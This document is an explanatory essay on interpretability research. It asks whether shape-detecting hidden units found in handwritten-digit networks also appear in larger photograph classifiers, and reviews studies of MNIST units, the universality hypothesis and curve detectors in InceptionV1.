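# Do shape-detecting neurons found in handwritten-digit networks reappear in larger image networks?

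## Units, features and what it means for a detector to generalise

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a label, such as "7" or "whippet". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are made of a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the products and passes the sums on. People choose the layout of the layers. Training sets the weights by starting from random values and adjusting them slightly after each batch of labelled examples, until the network labels most examples correctly. The layers between the pixels and the label are called hidden layers, and their elements are called hidden units.

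Some hidden units in small networks trained on handwritten digits seem to respond to one recognisable shape, such as a slanted stroke, an arc or a closed loop. Perhaps training on almost any images produces such units, or perhaps digit images contain little besides pen strokes for a unit to respond to. Telling these explanations apart requires studying other networks and other images, and agreeing on what would count as finding the same unit again.

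### Digits and photographs

MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *THE MNIST DATABASE*). Each image is 28 by 28 pixels and belongs to one of ten classes, the digits 0 to 9. A pixel value of 0 means background and 255 means full ink, so the digits usually appear on a screen as white strokes on black. The writers were Census Bureau employees and high-school students (Yadav and Bottou, *Cold Case*, 2019). The makers of MNIST scaled every digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and then centred it by its centre of mass. About 81 per cent of the pixels are background, according to *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023).

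The task is also easy. In LeCun and colleagues' 1998 results, a linear classifier, which has no hidden units, mislabels 12 per cent of the test digits. A network with 300 hidden units mislabels 4.7 per cent, and LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, mislabels 0.95 per cent. A program can therefore label most digits correctly without any shape detector, so good accuracy on MNIST is weak evidence that a network has formed one.

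ImageNet is a collection of photographs that held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories in August 2014, but the name usually refers to the smaller set that researchers used for a yearly recognition contest. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) lists 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images in that set. They were gathered from Flickr and other search engines and sorted into 1,000 classes. The classes include 120 breeds of dog, so a network has to distinguish animals with much the same outline. Networks commonly receive these photographs at about 224 by 224 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, that makes 150,528 numbers, 192 times as many as in an MNIST digit.

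Photographs differ from MNIST digits in content as well as scale. A line in a photograph is usually the boundary between two surfaces, and either side may be the brighter one. Objects vary in size and position, and fur, grass and brickwork fill areas that would be blank in MNIST. The word "curve" also means something different, because some curve-detecting units in a photograph network respond to arcs with a radius of around 60 pixels, more than twice the width of an MNIST image.

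### What a unit computes

Take a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in which ink counts as 1 and background as 0, and give a unit these nine weights:

```
-1   2  -1
-1   2  -1
-1   2  -1
```

The unit multiplies each pixel by the weight in the same place and adds up the nine products. A vertical stroke down the middle column gives 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. A horizontal stroke across the middle row gives −1 + 2 − 1 = 0. A patch full of ink also gives 0, because the weights in each row cancel. If the vertical stroke moves one pixel to the left, the sum is −3. Most networks then apply a non-linear function to the sum, commonly the ReLU, which replaces any negative number with zero.

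A grid of weights like this is a filter, and the unit is a feature detector because it responds strongly to one feature, here a vertical stroke, and weakly otherwise. But a single dot of ink in the centre gives 2, and so does a full vertical stroke at a third of the brightness, so we cannot tell a dot from a faint line by the output alone. A black stroke on a white ground gives −6, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the unit misses it. This doesn't matter on MNIST, where strokes are always brighter than their surroundings, but on photographs the unit would miss half of the lines.

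Units in later layers do the same arithmetic on the outputs of earlier units. A unit that adds up several stroke detectors at neighbouring places, each tilted a little further than the last, responds to a curve. A unit's role depends on both its incoming weights and its effect on later layers and the output. For example, two networks might both contain the vertical-stroke filter above, but its response might raise the score for "1" in one network and get a weight near zero from later layers in the other.

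### Fully connected, convolutional and transformer networks

In a fully connected layer, every unit has its own weight for every number in the layer below. A first-layer unit on MNIST has 784 weights, one per pixel, and can hold the stroke filter at only one spot, with zeros everywhere else. The same stroke elsewhere in the image falls on different weights, so the unit detects the stroke only in one place. A 3 by 3 patch fits into a 28 by 28 image in 676 positions, so a layer that detected vertical strokes everywhere would need 676 units and 529,984 weights, and nothing in the training procedure would make those units learn the same filter.

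This limitation is hard to see on MNIST because its makers put every digit in the same place. Even a half-pixel shift matters. Yadav and Bottou found that a rounding error had left the average digit half a pixel off centre, and that training on correctly centred digits gives substantially worse results on the standard test images.

A convolutional layer slides one small filter across the whole image and computes the weighted sum at each position. The nine weights of the stroke filter produce a map of 676 outputs, with a high value wherever a vertical stroke occurs. If the pattern moves, the response moves with it, a property formally called translation equivariance (*Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland*, 2024). Feucht and Bau (2024) note in *Neuron Interpretation* that some researchers call the whole map a channel and reserve "neuron" for a single position in it, while others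 call the filter with its map a neuron. It makes sense to count the whole channel as one unit, since all of its positions share the same weights and so respond to the same pattern. Most studies of photograph classifiers examine AlexNet, VGG, InceptionV1 and the residual networks (ResNets), which are all convolutional.

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced a later design, the vision transformer, in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). It cuts the image into square patches. For example, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers, adds a learned code for the patch's position and sends the lists through two alternating kinds of layer. Self-attention layers mix information between patches, near or far. The other kind, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, is a small fully connected network that applies the same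 weights to every patch separately. The hidden neurons of these MLPs are the natural candidates for shape-detecting units.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that convolutional networks have locality and translation equivariance built into every layer, whereas a transformer's self-attention layers are global and the network has to learn the spatial relations between patches from scratch. A stroke shifted by exactly 16 pixels is processed with the same patch weights, but one shifted by five pixels is not. With less built in, the transformers needed more data. Trained on ImageNet alone, they scored a few percentage points below ResNets of similar size, and they caught up or moved ahead after training on 14 million to 300 million images.

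These differences affect how much we can conclude from a recurring detector. Two convolutional networks share a design that favours small local patterns, so if both contain stroke detectors, the design may be part of the reason. If a transformer contained the same detectors, it would be harder to attribute them to its design.

### Features that no single unit carries

An activation is a unit's output for a particular image. A feature is a property of the input that a network's activations track, such as a curve at a given angle. The simplest arrangement is one unit per feature, but training does not guarantee it. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They checked whether a subtle likeness between cats and cars might explain this, and found that the unit responds separately to whiskers,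 furry legs and shiny bonnets. A unit that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic.

A direction is a weighted combination of the units in a layer. A single unit is the simplest case, with a weight of 1 on that unit and 0 on the rest. If a network represents "curve open to the left" as a mixture of twenty units, that mixture is the feature's direction, and none of the twenty has to look like a curve detector on its own.

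Superposition is the storing of more features than a layer has units, by giving each feature its own direction. For example, two units can store three features if their activations can be negative. The two activations are the axes of a plane, and the features are directions in that plane, 120 degrees apart. When only one feature is present, the reading along its own direction is 1 and the readings along the other two are −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so only the feature that is present still has a reading. When two features are present together, each partly cancels the other and both readings fall to 0.5. The scheme therefore suits features that seldom occur in the same image. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports triangles like this, among other shapes, in small trained ReLU networks. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a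 survey of research on the internal workings of networks, that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. They add that polysemantic units can arise even when there are enough units for every feature.

A search through single units in a larger network could therefore find no digit-style detectors for strokes or loops, even though the network represents those shapes well.

### Four things "generalise" can mean

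The claim that a detector generalises can be an answer to any of these questions:

- **Does the same unit respond properly to new images?** The weights stay as they are and only the input changes. A loop detector from an MNIST network might respond to loops in unfamiliar handwriting and fail on a loop of rope in a photograph.
- **Does a similar unit form in another training run?** Here the architecture and the data stay the same, and the random starting weights differ, usually along with the order of the examples.
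- **Does a similar unit form in another architecture?** The comparison might be between a convolutional network and a transformer, both trained on ImageNet.
- **Does a similar unit form in a network trained on other data?** Going from digits to photographs is an extreme case. Going from one collection of photographs to another is a mild one.

Only the question about new images concerns one particular unit. The others require matching units in one network to units in another, and unit numbers don't help. If two hidden units in a layer swap places, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes exactly what it did before, so unit 17 in one training run has no special relation to unit 17 in the next. Researchers have to match units by comparing their responses, weights or effects, and these comparisons can produce different matches.

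Many comparisons are between networks that differ in several ways. InceptionV1 trained on ImageNet differs from a small fully connected network trained on MNIST in starting weights, architecture, data, image size and number of classes. If a detector from the digit network has no counterpart in InceptionV1, any of those differences could be the reason.

Fine-tuning, the common practice of training an already trained network on a new task, also makes it harder to tell whether a detector formed independently. Dosovitskiy and colleagues first trained their transformers on a large dataset, then replaced the final prediction layer with one that had an output for each class of the new task, and continued training on a smaller dataset. Any detector in the resulting network may be left over from the first round of training. Its survival is some evidence that it remained useful, but does not show that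 the new data would have produced it. Ten networks fine-tuned from the same ImageNet weights therefore amount to one observation of how a detector forms. To test whether a detector forms again independently, each network must be trained from a new random initialisation.

### The universality hypothesis

Olah and colleagues gave the strongest general answer in 2020, as one of three claims they called speculative: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit is a group of features and the weights that connect them. The claim covers networks that differ in training run, architecture and training data. Because it includes circuits, it applies to how networks build features as well as to what units respond to.

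Their evidence was thin, and they called it anecdotal. They had seen a couple of low-level features, including curve detectors, in AlexNet, InceptionV1, InceptionV3 and residual networks, and also in networks trained on Places365, a collection of scenes, instead of ImageNet. All of those networks are convolutional and all of the images are photographs, so the observations don't show whether the same features form in transformers or in networks trained on handwritten digits.

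The hypothesis matters because interpreting a network is laborious. If a strong form of it holds, researchers could compile the "periodic table of visual features" that Olah and colleagues imagine, and use it to recognise in new networks what they had already worked out in earlier ones. If it fails, they would have to interpret each network from scratch, and it would make sense to concentrate on a few important models. Studying MNIST networks would then teach them little about other networks. The essay also allows for intermediate cases, in which only some lessons carry over.

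Barez and colleagues later split the universality claim into a weak form, in which networks arrive at similar algorithms or recurring patterns of computation, and a strong form, in which their internal representations converge. They find support for the weak form but less for the strong one, where recent studies have shown the results to be fragile. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small language models, objects that the hypothesis lacks an operational specification. It proposes that separately trained networks have the same features only up to a rotation, meaning that rotating one network's activation space can align its feature directions with the other's. A rotation generally turns a single unit into a mixture of units, so if the proposal also held for the hidden layers of vision networks, features could be universal even though individual detectors were not.

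In the broadest recent comparison of vision networks, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) avoided comparing single units for a related reason. They judged that individual neurons have no canonical counterpart in other models. Instead, they measured which images each of 162 models represents as similar, broke each model's similarity pattern into 50 dimensions, and scored how consistently each dimension recurs in the other models. After a correction for chance, scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, out of a possible 1, and most models had both widely shared and idiosyncratic dimensions. Neither architecture nor training data explained which dimensions recurred. This is good evidence that universality comes in degrees, but it bears only indirectly on strokes and curves, because the main analysis used the layer just before the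 output, where the shared dimensions mostly concerned kinds of object.

Two units can also respond similarly while detecting different features. Olah and colleagues give the example of a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies, which would respond to many of the same photographs. The same confusion can arise with MNIST, where a unit that responds to closed loops and a unit that responds to a dark gap with ink on both sides would both respond to most zeros. The standard Olah and colleagues set, and admitted they had not yet met, was to characterise several features carefully and then show that those same features, not just correlated ones, form across many models.

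## What hidden units in handwritten-digit networks respond to

Most of the evidence for stroke, curve and loop detectors in digit networks is visual. Researchers display a unit's weights as an image, or collect the digits that activate it most, and name the shape that stands out. These pictures often show strokes, but it is harder to tell whether the shape is specific to that unit, common across the layer, or simply common in the digits.

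### Searching for the input that excites a unit

Among all images of the same overall strength (the sum of the squared pixel values), the one proportional to the weights of a unit in the first hidden layer excites that unit most, because it produces the largest weighted sum. A unit in the second or third layer has no weights on the pixels, so Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, searched for the image that excites it most, using a method they called activation maximisation. They began with random pixels, worked out how a small change to each pixel would change the unit's activation, and moved the image a step in the direction that raised it. After every step they rescaled the image to the average strength of the training images, since otherwise it could excite the unit more just by growing brighter. They stopped when the activation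 stopped rising.

They applied it to two kinds of fully connected network, each with three hidden layers. Neither kind needs labels. A stacked denoising autoencoder learns to restore images corrupted by noise, and a deep belief network learns to generate images like those in its training set. One version of each learned from 2.5 million MNIST digits with artificial distortions, and another from 100,000 patches of natural scenes, each 12 by 12 pixels.

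According to Feucht and Bau's description of the published images, early units in the digit networks seemed to select lines and curves in particular positions, and late units responded to entire digits. Erhan and colleagues called some of the third-layer patterns "pseudo-digits". An autoencoder of the same design, trained on natural patches, had Gabor-like filters in its first layer, which respond to an edge or a few parallel stripes at one angle within a small area. Some units in its second and third layers detected corners. Strokes and edges are related because both are local and have an orientation, but an MNIST stroke is a bright band with dark on both sides, while an edge is bright on one side only.

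Two checks suggest that these patterns are real properties of the units. For each unit, searches from nine random starting images mostly arrived at roughly the same pattern. This surprised Erhan and colleagues, because a third-layer unit is a complicated function of the pixels and could have had many peaks. They also tested each unit's pattern on the other units and found that it mostly excited the unit it came from.

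Erhan and colleagues also fixed a second-layer unit of the digit belief network at 1 and let the network generate images. The average of those images almost always looked like a digit, or two digits superimposed, whereas activation maximisation had produced something more like part of a digit for the same units. The results can differ because generated images have to look like digits, so a unit that needs only a curve at the bottom will still produce a whole 5 or 0. Whether a unit is classed as a curve unit or a digit unit therefore depends partly on the method used.

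The features also depended on how the networks were trained. The belief network's first layer did not learn Gabor-like filters from natural patches, and Erhan and colleagues note that changing the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) can produce qualitatively different features. They also found that the two architectures learned quite different features overall. When they enlarged the natural patches to 20 by 20 pixels, the search no longer converged on a single pattern for each unit. They suspected that the search had worked before only because digits and tiny patches are simple. If they were right, that simplicity may also partly explain why units in digit networks look easy to interpret.

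### Digits against natural scenes

Testolin, Piccolini and Suweis (2018) made a similar comparison in *Deep learning systems as complex networks*. Their digit network was a deep belief network with hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units. Their natural-image network had a single layer of 1,000 units and learned from 80,000 patches of 40 by 40 pixels. They displayed each first-layer unit's weights as an image, which they called its receptive field. They saw blobs and small strokes in the first layer of the digit network. One example unit is tuned to a vertical line near the side of the image. Another has positive weights in a ring and negative weights inside it, so it looks like a loop detector. Deeper units had more complex fields, including edge detectors and digit shapes.

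The pictures of deeper units call for more caution. Testolin and colleagues drew them by adding up the fields of the units below, each weighted by its connection to the deeper unit, and skipping the non-linear function between layers. Erhan and colleagues had tried a similar shortcut, which seemed to recover only parts of the patterns their search had found.

Testolin and colleagues also sorted each network's first-layer fields into 20 groups by visual similarity. They grouped the two networks separately and did not match digit units with natural-image units, so their study doesn't show which detectors the networks share. Overall, training on digits pushed the weights towards negative values, while training on natural patches left the average near zero. The researchers suggest that MNIST's uniform black background may be responsible. Many digit units had positive weights on a spot or a straight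 edge and negative weights on the rest of the image. Such a unit responds to ink in one place and a lack of ink elsewhere. It would probably do badly on photographs, where the rest of the image is seldom blank.

The two networks also differed in depth and image size, so the background is only one possible cause. Many of the digit network's 2,000 third-layer units had exactly the same receptive field, which complicates any count of detectors and suggests that the layer was larger than the task required.

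### Random directions look just as meaningful

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, questioned whether single units deserve this attention at all. They took the 10,000 MNIST test images, which their network had not seen in training, and picked out the ones that gave a unit its highest activations. They then described what those images had in common:

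- One unit seemed to prefer a round stroke at the bottom.
- Another seemed to prefer a diagonal straight stroke.
- The images for a third shared a round stroke at the upper left.
- The images for a fourth shared either a round stroke at the top or a straight stroke at the bottom.

This list is weaker evidence for stroke detectors than it appears, because Szegedy and colleagues found equally similar images using random directions. They gave every unit in the layer a random weight and ranked the images by the weighted sum of activations instead of by one unit's activation. The top images for one random direction seemed to share a loop at the lower left, those for another a round stroke at the top, and those for a third a round stroke at the upper right. For a fourth, they seemed to have either a straight stroke at the top or a round one at the bottom. Szegedy and colleagues found the same thing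 with photographs in AlexNet, and concluded that the meaningful information lies in the whole space of activations and not in individual units.

The result is not very surprising, because images that look alike produce similar activations throughout a layer, and therefore similar weighted sums, whatever the weights are. The top ten images in a ranking of 10,000 are extreme cases, and images that are extreme in the same way tend to look alike. MNIST digits are uniform in size and position, which makes the resemblance easier to see.

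The unit with the diagonal-stroke images does respond strongly to those images. But because of the control, we can't infer that the network itself uses this unit to detect diagonal strokes, since we could have given a similar label to a random mixture of units. So if a researcher finds a "diagonal-stroke unit" in each of two networks by looking at top images, the match is weak evidence that both networks learned the same thing.

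Top images also can't show that a unit stays inactive when its feature is absent, because they leave out the other 9,990 images. Even the strong responses are ambiguous. The images for the diagonal-stroke unit were mostly 2s, so the unit might respond to 2s written with a straight diagonal but not to the same diagonal in a 7.

Szegedy and colleagues judged the likeness by eye, showed only a few examples, and gave no count of how often units and random directions look meaningful. They also contradict themselves about which network they used. In the setup section, they list two kinds of network for MNIST, a fully connected classifier and a classifier on top of an autoencoder. In the results section, they say the units came from a convolutional network trained on MNIST, but in a later section, on images altered to fool the networks, they say they had no MNIST results for convolutional models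 yet. We therefore don't know whether the stroke-preferring units could respond to a stroke anywhere in the image or only in one place, though the objection to labelling units by their top images holds either way.

In a later rotation test on photograph networks, single units matched recognisable concepts more often than random mixtures of units did, which partly answers the objection. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) summarises this line of work as showing that the interpretability of units is "basis-dependent", meaning that it changes with the set of directions one inspects, and that a unit's selectivity poorly predicts its importance for the task. Neither finding settles the matter for digit networks, but together they suggest testing whether a unit is special separately from whether it is useful.

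### Whole-digit templates

Directions in a layer's activations might be a better place to look than single units. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes, Jermyn, Templeton and three colleagues report training fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST, with one to three layers of 16 to 64 units. The individual units appeared "inscrutable" to them. They then looked for the directions the networks use by applying dictionary learning, which here means learning a large set of directions such that a few of them, added together, reproduce the layer's activations for any given image.

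The directions often looked interpretable, and they corresponded to whole digits. Each digit usually had several directions, which matched slightly different ways of drawing it. Their effects on the output were consistent with this, since a direction for "0" raised the score for "0". Jermyn and colleagues had also considered that the networks might describe a digit by its parts, such as edges, lines or loops at different positions, but they saw nothing like that. They do expect to see such parts in the early layers of a convolutional network.

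This task might favour templates. A network with no hidden layer has one set of 784 weights per digit, so it can hold only one template for all the ways of writing a 7. *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (2025) compares two such networks, one trained with the usual objective and one with an alternative that draws each digit's weights towards the average image of that digit. They scored 92.50 and 92.49 per cent on the test digits, but the weights aligned clearly with the average images only under the alternative objective. With a hidden layer, an obvious improvement is to store several templates per digit, such as one for a 7 with a crossbar and one for a 7 without.

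Templates also suit superposition, as Anthropic's researchers point out. An image contains only one digit, so templates for different digits are never needed together, and a small layer can store many of them with little interference. But a single 5 contains several parts, including a horizontal bar, a short vertical and a bowl, so the directions for these parts would interfere with each other in nearly every 5, which is a real problem for a layer with 16 units.

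The architecture also favours whole-digit templates over stroke detectors. A fully connected layer can't reuse a stroke detector elsewhere in the image, and MNIST digits are centred, so a whole-digit template lines up with them.

Dictionary learning may bias the results towards templates. It favours descriptions that use few directions at a time, and a 5 can be described with one template instead of three parts. A network that worked with strokes might still yield templates under this method, because digits are common combinations of strokes.

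Jermyn and colleagues had no clear evidence that the templates were the network's "true features" and not just clusters of similar images. They had hoped that the error in reproducing the activations would fall quickly as they added directions and then level off, which would have hinted at the number of real features, but it didn't. To make the error small, they needed either about as many directions as there were images in the dataset or many active directions per image. The best evidence for the templates was their effect on the correct output scores, but a cluster of similar 0s would also be expected to raise the score for "0". The researchers asked readers to treat the work like preliminary results at a lab meeting.

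This seems to conflict with the strokes that Erhan and colleagues and Testolin and colleagues saw, but their networks learned to restore or generate digits. A network that must produce every pixel benefits from parts it can combine, while a classifier only has to get the label right. Erhan and colleagues reported similar observations after training with labels, but they started that training from weights learned without labels, so the strokes may have been left over from the earlier stage.

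### Digit parts in bilinear networks

An ordinary ReLU layer makes it hard to work out from the weights alone which inputs matter to an output. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoided the problem by changing the layer. A bilinear unit computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them:

```
activation = (a · x)(b · x)
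```

Here x is the list of inputs, a and b are two lists of weights, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Multiplying out the brackets leaves only products of two inputs, each with a coefficient. The score for a digit is a weighted sum of such units, so it has the same form. If we write its coefficients in a square table Q, with one row and one column per input, the score is xᵀQx. We can always make Q symmetric, because the product of inputs 3 and 8 is the same as that of inputs 8 and 3.

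A standard theorem of linear algebra says that a symmetric table splits into perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors, each with a number called its eigenvalue. The score becomes

```
score = λ₁(e₁ · x)² + λ₂(e₂ · x)² + ...
```

where the e's are the eigenvectors and the λ's are their eigenvalues. Nothing is approximate here. An eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue can only raise the score for the digit, and one with a negative eigenvalue can only lower it.

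For example, a unit with two inputs, p and q, might compute (p + q)(p − q), so that both of its weighted sums mix the inputs. The product expands to p² − q², so the eigenvectors are p alone, with eigenvalue 1, and q alone, with eigenvalue −1. The eigenvectors make it clear that p counts for the digit and q against it, which is not obvious from the unit's weights.

Squaring makes an eigenvector respond to a boundary between ink and background, whichever side the ink is on. Suppose an eigenvector has a weight of 0.7 on one pixel and −0.7 on its neighbour. Ink on either pixel alone gives 0.49, and ink on both gives 0. A ReLU unit with the same weights would not respond to ink on the second pixel alone.

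Pearce and colleagues trained networks with one bilinear layer and projected the eigenvectors back onto the pixels. On MNIST, the leading positive eigenvector for each digit emphasised a curve segment typical of it or resembled the whole digit. For 5, the first two positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two detect the bottom segment. The negative ones mostly detect signs that the digit is something else, such as an upward curve at the top right where a 5 would have its horizontal stroke. Pearce and colleagues also built a mask from an eigenvector for 3 and added it to test images. The network mistook more of the images for 3s, and its accuracy fell further than with a mask of the same pixels in shuffled order.

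These are parts of digits, the kind Anthropic's researchers had looked for without success. But they are directions in the layer's input space, not units, so the network need not have a hidden unit that detects the top stroke of a 5. The method also forces the eigenvectors for one digit to be perpendicular to each other, and Pearce and colleagues warn that a single eigenvector may combine several features.

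An eigenvector's role is hard to read without the others that act on the same output. *Weight-based Decomposition*, an earlier paper by three of the same researchers (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), gives a clear example. The three images that most activated the leading positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s, so anyone labelling it by its top images would have called it a 4 detector. The leading negative eigenvector for 1 responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, so it probably cancels the effect on 4s and leaves the 1s.

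The eigenvectors recur when a network is retrained from new random weights. Pearce and colleagues measured this by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones. For networks of equal size, the leading eigenvectors had a similarity between 0.8 and 0.9, and the similarity was higher between larger networks. The earlier paper looked for the best match for each eigenvector instead of comparing them in order, and found a similarity of about 0.9 for the top five or so per digit. The similarity fell to between 0.5 and 0.6 for a comparison with a network a tenth as wide.

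This is the best evidence so far that separate digit networks learn the same features, but the numbers are hard to interpret without a null baseline. Any two eigenvectors for the digit 5 would be somewhat similar just because both have large weights where 5s have ink. The networks compared also share an architecture and training data, and differ only in their random initialization and, in one case, their width.

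The features changed when Pearce and colleagues trained the same kind of network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. The leading eigenvectors detected local edges, for example at the gap between trouser legs. The images have the same size and format as MNIST digits, so this is a much cleaner comparison than one between digits and ImageNet. One likely explanation is that a garment is a filled shape whose outline distinguishes it from other garments, while a digit consists only of strokes. If so, stroke features arise partly because the digits are handwritten, and even a modest change of subject replaces them with edge features.

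The eigenvectors also depend on how the network is trained. Without added noise in the training images, they put large weights on outlying pixels that few digits reach, which is a sign of overfitting. With more noise, they looked more like digits. When Pearce and colleagues shifted the training digits by up to seven pixels, several eigenvectors showed similar patterns in different places. This fits the idea that the fixed position of MNIST digits makes a fully connected network less likely to learn the same part many times.

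The eigenvectors may also resemble digits just because Pearce and colleagues looked for what raises each digit's score. They tried another decomposition that does not start from the digit labels. The most important output direction it found separates 1, 4 and 7, which have a prominent vertical line, from digits with a prominent horizontal line, mainly 5. So at least some of what the layer computes concerns strokes that several digits share.

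### Recent work on units in digit networks

Researchers at Anthropic expected a convolutional network to learn edges, lines and loops. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, studied the units of one such network, a LeNet that labels more than 99 per cent of MNIST test digits correctly. They used 1,024 test images to measure how strongly each unit favours each digit. For each unit, they gave more weight to images on which it is more active, then took half the logarithm of the factor by which this changed the odds of the digit. One unit, for example, favours 3 with a strength of 2.36, which corresponds to multiplying the odds of a 3 by about 112. That would raise a 10 per cent chance to roughly 93 per cent.

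For the digit 3, units in the early layers had fairly low strengths, and units in the later layers had high strengths, either for or against the digit. Hornischer and Leitgeb take this as consistent with early layers that detect basic shapes. We would expect low strengths if early units detected strokes that many digits share, but also if they responded to overall brightness or to nothing in particular, so we can't conclude from this result that they are stroke detectors.

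Their interventions provide more evidence about the later units. For images of a given digit, they took the 20 units in a hidden fully connected layer that counted most strongly against that digit, and pushed their activations far in the opposite direction. The network then changed its answer in every case for all digits except 1. Getting the network to answer with a chosen digit was harder, and worked about 60 per cent of the time for most digits. These units clearly affect the output, but the experiment can't identify the role of any single one because it changes 20 at once and tests their effect on digit labels.

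Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla (2026), in *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes*, use a fully connected network with hidden layers of 64 and 16 units. For each unit, they average all the training images that activate it and subtract the average of those that don't. The result is easy to compute but can mislead. If a unit responds to both the top of a 5 and the bottom of a 2, the average would blend the two, and the blend might look like a shape that the unit never responds to. They conclude from the weights into the output layer that the classifier does not rely on any single hidden unit. For instance, one unit strongly raises the score for 3, while another lowers it.

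Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing for shapes in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*. They looked for rules of the form "if this unit's activation is above one value and that unit's is below another, the feature is present" in the fully connected layers of a convolutional MNIST network. Besides the ten digits, their features included "Line" (a 1, 4 or 7) and "Circle" (a 0, 6, 8 or 9). They kept the rule that covered the most training images without an error and tried it on the test images.

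| Feature | Share of the rule's detections that were correct | Share of images with the feature that the rule found |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 99.3 to 100% | 53 to 90% |
| Line (1, 4, 7) | 100% | 29% |
| Circle (0, 6, 8, 9) | 99% | 30% |

The rules for lines and circles were almost never wrong but missed about 70 per cent of the images. If a few units had responded to any line or any circle, a simple rule should have found far more. About a third of the Line group are 1s, so a rule that recognised most 1s and nothing else would have done equally well. This is weak evidence against general line and circle detectors in the layers that Formica and colleagues examined, because those layers come late in the network and the rule for Line uses what appear to be the output scores for 7 and 4. Their rules did not use the convolutional layers, where we would expect to find stroke detectors.

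"Line" and "Circle" are also groups of digit labels, so a 4 counts as a line, not a circle, even if the writer closed its top into a loop, and a 9 counts as a circle even though it usually has a straight stem. To test whether a unit responds to lines, an experimenter has to vary the angle, length and curvature of strokes that aren't part of any digit.

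## Tests of curve-detecting units in networks trained on photographs

In experiments on networks trained on photographs, the best-studied units are curve detectors, each of which responds to an arc at one orientation. They are the closest known counterpart to a digit network's stroke unit. In 2020, Cammarata and colleagues examined ten curve detectors in InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier with about 10,000 units, for a series of articles in Distill, an online machine learning journal.

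The team chose curves partly because they are only slightly more complex than edges. Most researchers accept that the first layer of a network trained on photographs contains edge detectors, but many doubt that later units detect anything as definite as an ear or a wheel. Curves are also easy to draw, and the units that detect them are close enough to the pixels for researchers to trace their connections back to the input.

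To say that a unit detects curves can mean several things, and the team tried to establish four of them:

- Curves cause the response, and not something that tends to accompany curves.
- The unit tolerates differences in size, colour and texture.
- It has no second, unrelated trigger.
- Together, the ten units cover every orientation.

### Following one unit through the tests

The most detailed tests examined unit 379 in an early layer called 3b, written 3b:379. Cammarata's team began with activation maximisation, the search that Erhan and colleagues had applied to digit networks. Every search produced a curve, even when the team added a term that favoured differences between the images. If the unit had responded equally to two unrelated things, some searches should have produced each. The search also adds only what raises the activation, so the curve must be a cause of the response. However,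 the resulting images are extreme and unlike anything in ImageNet, and they don't show how the unit behaves on ordinary photographs.

On photographs, 3b:379 is usually inactive. Its average value before the ReLU is about −200, and it is positive in about 11 per cent of cases. Strong activations are much rarer than weak ones. The digit studies that relied on top images ignored almost all of this range, whereas Cammarata's team sampled images from every part of it:

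| Value before the ReLU | Typical images |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves like the one in the optimised image |
| Weakly positive | Curves that are too flat, slightly rotated or otherwise imperfect |
| Near zero | Straight lines, images with no arc, and some curves about 45 degrees off |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45 degrees off |

The unit's activation falls steadily as the curve gets further from the preferred one, which is much better evidence that the unit detects curves than similarity among the images that activate it most.

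Many of the photographs that activated the unit most strongly show clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To check, the team worked out which units in the previous layer were responsible for these activations. The value before the ReLU is a weighted sum, so each earlier unit contributes its activation multiplied by its weight. The team turned these contributions back into pictures, which showed the curves in the photographs.

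Without seeing the unit's activations, Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images, and curves more than 45 degrees off. The groups corresponded well to different ranges of activation. Some images that he had not labelled as curves did activate the unit, and the team found subtle curves in many of them by tracing the contributions from the previous layer. They concluded that the unit may be better than a person at spotting faint curves. That may be right, but only one person labelled the images, and the team used the network's own weights to overrule his labels.

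Strong activations are so rare that they barely show up in a plain count of cases, so the team also weighted each case by the size of its activation, since larger activations affect later layers more. For example, if a unit has an activation of 1 in 100 cases and of 100 in one case, that one case accounts for half of the total. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves make up 55 per cent of the expected activation of 3b:379. The other 45 per cent comes from images that Cammarata put in the other groups, which the team attributes to labelling errors and noise. Most images of curves seem to fall where the unit responds weakly or not at all, though the team thinks this is partly due to labelling errors. They gave no figure for the share of curves the unit misses, so we know less about how reliably it finds curves than about what it responds to.

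In the next test, the team gradually rotated photographs that excited one curve detector. As that unit's activation fell, the activation of the unit with the next orientation rose. This suggests that the ten units detect rotated versions of the same feature.

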